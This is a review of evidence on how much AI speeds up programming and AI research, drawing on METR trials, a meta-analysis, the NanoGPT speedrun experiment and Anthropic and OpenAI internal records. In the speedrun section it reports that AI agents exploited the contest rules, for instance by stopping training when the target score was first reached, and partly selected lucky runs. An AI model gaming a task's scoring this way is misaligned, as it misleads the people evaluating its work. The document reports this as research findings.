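For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task.

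Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each and earned $150 an hour. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and ran it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The unadjusted averages differed by 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this using the developers' own predictions.

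The slowdown was unexpected. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning experts one of 38%. The developers misjudged AI's effect even though they were reasonably good at predicting how long tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times.

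Screen recordings show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them, and they were also idle slightly more often. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- developers expected too much of AI, which may have led them to use it where it did not help
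- they knew their own code so well that AI had little to add
- the projects were large and complicated, and AI handled them poorly
- AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions
- AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that people build up about a project

The developers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, which fits the second explanation. That explanation would also help reconcile this trial with the earlier ones, because Peng's freelancers were starting a new program and Google's engineers were editing code they had never seen. But the trial was too small to test the five explanations separately, and Becker and colleagues call the evidence for them speculative.

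The data give little support to the idea that inexperience with Cursor caused the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but those who had slowed down by a similar amount, and nobody clearly got faster over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Developers may also have traded speed for comfort. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor after the trial. It is reasonable to prefer a slower but less tiring way of working, but a trial that measures only time would show this only as a slowdown.

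Sixteen people working on old, demanding projects do not represent programmers in general. Becker and colleagues thought that developers might see large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better AI might soon speed up even the work they had studied.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

METR's developers mistook a slowdown for a speedup, but people can also underestimate how much AI helps them. Peng's freelancers estimated that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, far less than the measured gain.

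In both trials, people seem to have learned little from using the tool about how it affected their speed. Peng and colleagues showed a one-minute video about Copilot to the programmers who had worked without it and asked how much it would have helped them. Their average guess was 35%, the same as that of the programmers who had used it. METR's developers barely changed their estimate after months of timed work. People may be reporting a general impression of how good AI is rather than remembering how long they took.

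Rush told Davison in the IBM article *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial does not fully explain the gap. A fixed correction can't turn survey answers into measured speedups, because the error differs in size and even direction between the two trials.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were spreading among open-source developers. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

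The table converts the results of all these trials into task speedups. A number below 1 means that AI slowed people down.

| Trial | Work | Task speedup | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | one new program | 2.26 | 1.27 to 9.1 |
| Cui and colleagues | normal work at three firms | 1.26 | 1.06 to 1.46 |
| Paradis and colleagues | one task in existing code | 1.27 | 0.97 to 1.67 |
| Becker and colleagues | tasks in developers' own projects | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
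| METR, returning developers | tasks in developers' own projects | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| METR, new developers | tasks in developers' own projects | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

The figure for the three firms assumes that developers worked the same hours with Copilot as without it.

At face value, the returning developers went from a slowdown to a modest speedup in less than a year. METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low, mainly because they leave out developers who refused to work without AI, who probably expected to benefit most from it.

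Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said that they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. This also makes the estimated speedup too small.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. This probably led more people to refuse, which pushes the estimate down further. The pay cut also makes the two trials harder to compare, because some of the change in who took part may have come from lower pay rather than better AI.

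Some developers gave up on tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If developers abandoned the tasks that would have taken longest without AI, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it was, so the study again underestimates the speedup.

Running agents in parallel also causes errors in the recorded times, and the direction of these errors is harder to judge. While an agent worked on one task, its user often started another, and then found it difficult to say how long either had taken. Counting the whole wait as working time made AI look too slow, while forgetting the minutes spent checking on the agent made it look too fast. Differences in quality could also bias the result either way, because some developers wrote a different amount of documentation or tests when they had AI, so the trial sometimes compared times for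 different work.

The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to estimate how much the missing tasks matter. TFD found that AI saved about 6% of developers' time over the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. If half of all tasks and developers were missing, and the missing half resembled the cases with the largest gains, the overall time saving would be about 20%.

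TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour large savings, but its method can only treat the missing tasks as similar to the best ones in the sample. If AI shortened a missing task from 20 hours to two, the saving would be far larger than any of these figures. The reanalysis makes a true saving of 20% easy to believe but does not rule out a larger one.

### Combining the results

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity from 2022 to 2025, ten of them randomized trials. Nine of the studies timed tasks, four counted commits (saved changes to code), and one counted lines of code. The researchers converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g, by dividing each difference by the standard deviation and correcting slightly for small samples.

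The pooled effect is 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. An effect of that size would move a developer from the middle of a group working without AI to above about 63% of it. Converting it into a task speedup requires knowing how much developers' speeds vary. The effect on how well students learned to program was not significant.

Results differ widely between studies, and an estimated 99% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance (the I² statistic). Maier and colleagues' figures imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.47 around the average of 0.33. If these effects follow a bell curve, AI would lower productivity in roughly a quarter of settings.

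The setting of a study explains about 36% of the variation in results. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two did not differ significantly from zero. Laboratory tasks are usually short and self-contained. Developers on real projects also have to understand old code, coordinate with colleagues and meet quality standards, and the tools in these studies helped less with that. The choice of AI tool, the programming language, the participants' experience and the use of random assignment had no significant influence, but 14 studies are too few to rule out an influence.

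The pooled effect may be too high. Studies with a lower risk of bias had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. The results are also lopsided in a way that can arise when researchers don't publish small studies with disappointing results, although a standard check found no sign of missing studies.

Maier and colleagues also added the studies one at a time in order of publication. The pooled effect stayed about the same while the underlying models improved greatly, so they suggest that model quality may not be the main driver of productivity. That conclusion goes too far, because a running average changes slowly even if the newest results are much higher, and the last studies date from 2025, when many developers were only starting to use agents.

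The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. In a wider review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used about five, so two studies can both report on productivity but share hardly any measures.

### Trials of newer agents

No published randomized trial appears to have compared the coding agents of late 2026 with working without AI. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (May 2026) argued that all existing productivity studies had tested tools that complete code or answer questions. This is a slight exaggeration, since developers in both METR trials used agents, but those trials are exceptions. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that randomized field experiments have compared AI with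 no AI, so they cannot show whether people get more done with a newer model than with an older one.

The closest thing to a recent agent trial, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), compared two kinds of AI. In it, 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a website with a variant of noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code directly, and half had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, which they had to adapt themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, and novices did as well as experts. But the agent group understood their code less well, and most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend the website without the agent.

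Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, so the trial cannot measure what the newest agents do. Balepur and colleagues gave the comparison group a limited chatbot partly because people in studies that forbid AI often use it anyway, which has made the effects of AI hard to measure.

METR has considered several ways to address the problem. Short, intensive, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to work without AI, but they cover less of a person's normal work. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from withholding some, but would lose the realism that distinguished the 2025 trial. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also prevent this, but even more people would refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

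### Work that people would not have done without AI

A well-run trial measures how a particular tool changes the time particular people take to do selected tasks. Even a reliable result may not apply to finished software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites research in which developers' gains from AI were smaller for projects and releases than for commits.

Trials also miss the "Cadillac tasks" that people take on only because AI has made them quick to do. Records of AI use include these tasks but tend to overstate their value. In an analysis separate from its trials, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time people actually spent gave time-savings factors of 1.5 to 13. The researcher who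 did the analysis thinks the true productivity gain was much lower. Epoch AI likewise treats its own estimates of this kind as an upper bound, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

In an invented example, a developer does nine ordinary tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one large task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. If the developer keeps the large task out of a trial, the trial will measure no speedup. Calculated from a record of all ten tasks, the speedup would be 1.9, because the developer did 38 hours' worth of work in 20 hours.

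Suppose that without AI the developer would have skipped the large task and done a tenth ordinary one. The large task was then worth at least two hours of the developer's time, or the developer would have skipped it even with AI, and less than 20, or the developer would have done it by hand. If it was worth only two hours, AI added nothing. If it was worth eight, AI made the 20 hours of work 1.3 times as valuable. Researchers cannot find the task's value by timing it, because the value depends on how useful the result was.

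## Experiments on research tasks

Some research tasks avoid part of this problem because anyone can check how good the result is. If the goal is to make a program run faster, an experimenter can time the program and measure how long people take to reach a given speed or how much it costs them. Most recent experiments on AI and research use tasks of this kind, mainly from AI research, where many goals already have a score.

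### Comparing two models instead of AI with no AI

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant tried to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further on new examples. METR gave each participant eight hours of active work and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 from February 2026 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

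Both groups had AI, so 1.8 is the gain from replacing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5, a better model. The speedup over working by hand is 1.8 times whatever speedup Opus 4.6 provides, which this comparison doesn't measure. The overall speedup would be 2.7 if Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast at this job, and 1.8 if it made no difference.

The design does avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second programming trial, where many developers refused to work without AI. Participants don't have to give up AI, and they can't hold back the jobs that AI does best, because METR sets the task. Counting only active work also makes it easier to time people whose agents run in the background. However, the 4.4 hours measure only human attention, not calendar time or the cost of computing power.

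This speedup is for optimising scripts, which is only part of a researcher's job. If a researcher spent half the week on such work, switching from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 would make them about 1.29 times as fast overall under Amdahl's law and 1.34 times as fast in the Cobb-Douglas case. Other research tasks might speed up less, because this one has a clear score and is mostly programming.

Even a small experiment of this kind has one advantage over studies inside AI companies: its evidence can be public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

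### What the same money buys from a person and from an agent

When an agent works alone, it uses no human hours, but its costs can still be measured. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on budgets below that level, while the person achieves more on budgets above it. The agent's costs include the fees for running the model and the computing power for its experiments.

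The measure assumes that agents make cheap progress at first and then run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR's staff compare this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only some of the apples picks those quickly, but running it again yields few more. If agents stopped falling behind at large budgets, there would be no crossing point and the measure would no longer apply. If that happened across all work at leading AI companies, AI research would count as automated by many definitions.

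Suppose, for example, that a person charges $2,500 for each 1% improvement, while an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 and then nothing more. The expenditure horizon is $2,500, because at that budget both have delivered 1%. But a sensible buyer would stop paying the agent after the first $500, and so would save only $2,000.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight specified chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest resembles real AI research in some ways. Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training, first appeared there and is now widely used.

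To estimate the cost of progress, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contestants about six of their improvements. These took around 140 hours and together brought a 9.8% speedup, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also used an AI model to estimate the hours from the code and discussions behind each record. The model's estimates were too low for the six known cases, and scaling them up to match gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% speedup cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

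These figures are also evidence on whether ideas get harder to find. The earliest records cost about $200 for each 1% improvement, mostly because contestants were borrowing techniques that others had already developed. Once those ran out, the cost per 1% rose more than tenfold, then stayed roughly level while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Ord's formula, a level cost means that β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, is close to 0. METR's staff doubt that β would stay near 0 over a wider range.

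One contestant told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That contestant and another had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing power across all their records. This is weak evidence about AI companies, whose models take vastly more computing power to train than the contest's model, which trains in two minutes.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The models worked alone for up to five days with 32 chips. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR reran their solutions. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest partly selects for lucky runs. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

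Opus 4.8 did best, with a genuine gain of about 1.5%. At the estimated price, a person would have achieved the same gain for about $3,750, well under the $10,000 limit on the agent's spending. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better setup would have wasted less, but doubts this would have changed the horizons much, because the agents had mostly stopped finding improvements.

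The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the agents' ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other ideas exploited the rules, for example by stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target score. The maintainer admired GPT-5.5's new way of loading data but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Such changes make this model train faster but are less likely to help with others.

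The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work, which METR calls very uncertain.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the price moves Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. METR says the ranking of the models stays roughly the same, but the two swap places at the lowest price. The finding that the agents achieved little in total is more secure. People had put an estimated $250,000 worth of labour into the contest, and the best agent added about as much as one or two ordinary human contributions.

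That finding is already dated. METR's test left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scores twice as high as Opus 4.8 on the Frontier-Bench test, costs less per task and wastes less effort on dead ends. These gains should raise the horizon, though they are not direct measurements of it. By September, METR (2026) was using a constrained version of the speedrun to test an even newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, before its release.

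The horizon also measures only agents working alone. A person who knows when to use an agent and when to take over could do better than either would alone, and someone who relies on it too much could do worse, as in METR's 2025 programming trial. METR's staff would like to compare the same kind of work with and without AI, but say such an experiment is hard to organise.

### Why longer tasks are harder to measure

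METR's best-known measure of AI is the time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which a model's success rate drops to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. METR calculates it by timing people on a large set of tasks and having the model attempt the same tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later.

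The range around that last figure ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the test could not locate the upper limit of its ability. Harder tasks would help, but they are difficult to create. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that most jobs that take people 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained. They depend on colleagues, earlier decisions or unwritten information, which makes them hard to turn into test questions.

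The human times are uncertain too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam notes that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times faster. A 12-hour horizon could therefore be little more than an hour of a specialist's work. Naam also argues that tests a computer can mark tend to have tidier tasks than real jobs.

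METR addressed some of these problems in its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set of tasks includes more open-ended ones, and some that would take people far longer than any in the old set. Their lengths are estimates, since timing people on such long tasks is slow and expensive. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

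In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The result for the designs depends on what METR's staff consider useful, but they are unusually well qualified to judge because they design such tests themselves. The task measured AI working alone, though, and a model that can't design a good test might still help a researcher build one faster.

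The gap may come from how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer immediately. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because success may take years to show and people may disagree about whether it has happened.

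Even the newest models fall short on ordinary research work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That standard is demanding, and work that misses it may still save time if someone can correct it quickly.

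### Judging which research is worth doing

Researchers can test separately how well AI models judge which projects to pursue. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. In August 2026 the best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts and 50% for a coin toss. Some proposals are much more valuable than others, and a poor choice can waste months.

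With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. It is also the highest of several noisy scores, so it is likely to be too high.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 1,099 machine learning proposals taken from papers submitted to a major conference. That many proposals would reduce the margin of error to about three points. The labels come from reviewers' ratings of whether the methods were sound, which is a narrower question than whether a project is worth doing.

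Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure of good judgment. Anthropic's researchers used it because they had nothing better, and they looked for cases where people agreed. But experts can share a fashion or a blind spot, and a model that disagreed with them for good reasons would score lower. The only way to find out whose judgment was better would be to carry out both proposals in each pair and see which taught researchers more.

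How much poor judgment slows research depends on the resources each attempt uses. Suppose that in each pair of possible projects, one is good and the other is worthless, and that experts pick the good one 77% of the time and AI 60% of the time. If AI also completes projects five times as fast, a team that leaves everything to AI finishes 3.9 times as many good projects as before. But if the team has a fixed number of places in a laboratory, faster work doesn't allow more projects, and the team finishes 22% fewer good ones. Letting people choose the projects and AI carry them out avoids the loss from worse choices in both cases, as long as people can choose quickly enough.

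### Outside AI research

Outside computing, the largest randomized comparison of researchers with and without AI comes from social science. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science* (Brodeur et al., 2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team tried to reproduce the numerical results of a published paper, looked for errors in it, and proposed further analyses to test its conclusions. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some had to let ChatGPT do the work with as little guidance as possible.

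Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results at about the same rate. The human-only teams' success rate was 57 percentage points higher than that of the AI-led teams. Human-only teams also found more major errors, about 0.7 more per team than AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than AI-led teams.

The AI-led teams did poorly, but this is weak evidence about 2026 because they used models from 2024, before agents could reliably run and correct an analysis over many hours. The result for the AI-assisted teams may stay relevant longer. They missed errors that unassisted people caught, perhaps because they trusted the AI's reading of the code or spent their time on prompts. Better models will find more errors themselves, but they may also lead people to check less.

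There is very little comparable evidence for laboratory science. Most studies of AI in biology have tested whether it helps people plan an experiment on paper or find information, and the few that involved hands-on work have mostly been very small or short. Many test whether AI could help untrained people handle dangerous organisms. We can't use these studies to estimate how much AI helps working scientists, because a novice learning to grow cells with AI is in a very different position from a biologist who has done it for twenty years.

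This gap matters because the boldest promises concern medicine, and results from programming don't transfer easily. An agent can test a change to the NanoGPT code in a couple of minutes and try again hundreds of times. A biologist may wait weeks for one result, then have to decide whether the method or the idea failed. The speed of such work depends on judgment and physical processes, which the experiments on AI research either found to be weak points or left out.

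Trials in laboratories would be slow and expensive. If AI made projects 20% faster, and the standard deviation of project length were normally half the average, a trial would need about 140 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. METR could collect hundreds of programming tasks in a few months because each took only a couple of hours, but laboratory projects often take a year or more and are rarely alike.

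A cheaper approach would be to randomize parts of the work, such as planning an experiment or analysing its data. That would measure task speedups, which researchers could put into the formulas to estimate roughly the effect on a whole project. A university or drug company could also give new AI tools to randomly chosen laboratories some months before the rest, as the three firms in Cui's study did with Copilot, and count completed experiments. Existing AI use in laboratories would make this comparison harder, as it did among programmers.

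## Records and measurements from inside AI companies

AI companies do a great deal of real research with the newest agents and keep detailed records of it, which would be hard to match in a university laboratory trial. But they don't have a comparison group of similar researchers working without AI, so anyone who uses the records has to work out separately how much of a change came from AI.

### Anthropic's figures

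*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that staff merged, up from a few per cent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Code per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise once Claude could run code as well as suggest it. This led to the eightfold increase that Kwa converts into a researcher uplift of about 2.5. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

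Some of the extra code is for work that people would have left undone. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were a "Cadillac task", meaning that the result was worth less than the time it would have taken to do by hand.

Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

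These numbers measure how fast the program runs, so they do not mean that research goes 52 times faster. They also depend on how much waste the program started with. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already spent two years removing waste, Opus 4.8 found a genuine gain of only about 1.5%.

Agents did well on one entire research project, about whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results on a scale where 0% was the weak supervisor's level and 100% was the strong model's level when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. Agents running on Claude reached 97% in 800 combined hours of running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

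Anthropic also tried to measure judgment. It picked 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave models the session up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, with access to how the session ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It rated the answer from Anthropic's best model better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

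Since Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, a score above 50% doesn't mean AI has better judgment than its users. The rise between the two dates is more informative, although each figure has a margin of error of almost nine percentage points.

### OpenAI's records

OpenAI has published two accounts of how its researchers use agents. *Research acceleration* (2026) came out on 6 September, and an update with the same main title followed on 18 November.

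In mid-August the company's research staff ran 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this means 24.8 hours of combined running time for each eight-hour human day, not three days' worth of finished research. The total includes an agent's running time whether or not it solves the problem.

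Use then grew quickly. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that by October agents were running for a total of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used about $2,400 of AI a day, and the top tenth of researchers each used about $23,000 or more.

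Records of whether agents succeeded are more useful than records of how long they ran. OpenAI had an AI model estimate how long a person would have needed for each task and judge whether the agent had succeeded.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could handle at this level of reliability roughly doubled in seven months, or grew slightly more than that.

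OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents. This could matter a lot because success varies widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 35% of jobs launching training runs, 29% of those building environments for training and testing models, and 25% of those writing code to run finished models. Suppose agents did only monitoring jobs and this last kind of coding job, and their success rates stayed at 79% and 25%. If the share of monitoring jobs rose from one fifth to two fifths, overall success would still rise from 36% to 47%.

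The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If many of those were failures, true success rates were lower. In the six months before September, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

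The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI also rose, reaching a record in August. But the company had much more computing power than a year earlier, so the increase may not be due to AI. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It thinks computing power may also matter more.

In August, new security rules led OpenAI to cut the computing power for one kind of training on its most advanced class of models by 59% in a week. Training on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if a lack of computing power was holding them back.

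### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Code, running time and completed tasks are means to better models, so METR tried to measure how quickly the models themselves were improving. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on an assessment with Anthropic's cooperation. They saw test scores for unreleased models and records of training methods, computing power, staff numbers, code and spending on agents, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

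METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, and team members disagreed with each other.

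METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute every year, which raises scores, but if compute grows by the same percentage each year, it should add roughly the same number of points each year. Compute would make scores rise faster only if its own growth sped up, which METR could check in the company's internal records.

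Other causes are harder to exclude. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but, in METR's view, could not explain why it lasted.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Staff interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having caused a doubling, though METR (2026) had found in May that an earlier Anthropic survey was poor evidence. Employees said that AI mostly helps people do research and seldom makes important contributions on its own.

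If progress is twice as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, the research speedup due to AI is about 1.8. It would be about 1.2 with METR's low figure of 1.3, and about 2.6 with its high figure of 3. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a speedup of 1.8 corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 4. That is well above Kwa's 2.5, but Kwa used data from the spring, before Anthropic had its latest internal models.

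METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no strong evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Outsiders can check very little of METR's work because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the key evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

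The exact figure matters because Anthropic has set itself a threshold of a twofold speedup. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the company reaches the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document put the central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

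METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. None of the measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, or even from 1.5.

### Telling a steeper line from a lucky model

To estimate a change in slope, analysts plot each model's score against its date. They fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one.

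The result depends heavily on where the break is placed when few models come after it. In Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, as summarised by hugobowne in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a break at Claude Opus 4.5 gives a rise from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. Moving the break one model later, to Opus 4.6, gives a ratio of 4.28, but the later line then covers only about two months. A score that is three points too high makes a slope measured over two months too steep by 18 points a year, compared with 3 over a full year.

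A curve that can bend will fit past scores at least as well as a straight line, even if progress never sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tests how well different curves predict later scores. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, using only the scores up to a certain date. It measured how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether dropping observations changed which curve predicted best.

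They applied this to four measures of AI ability. Progress had accelerated on three: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Two straight lines described the progress best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup AI companies have not focused on in training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might have gone unnoticed.

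Several other curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate. METR's result also depends on the method of analysis. Its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers chance variation under one method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

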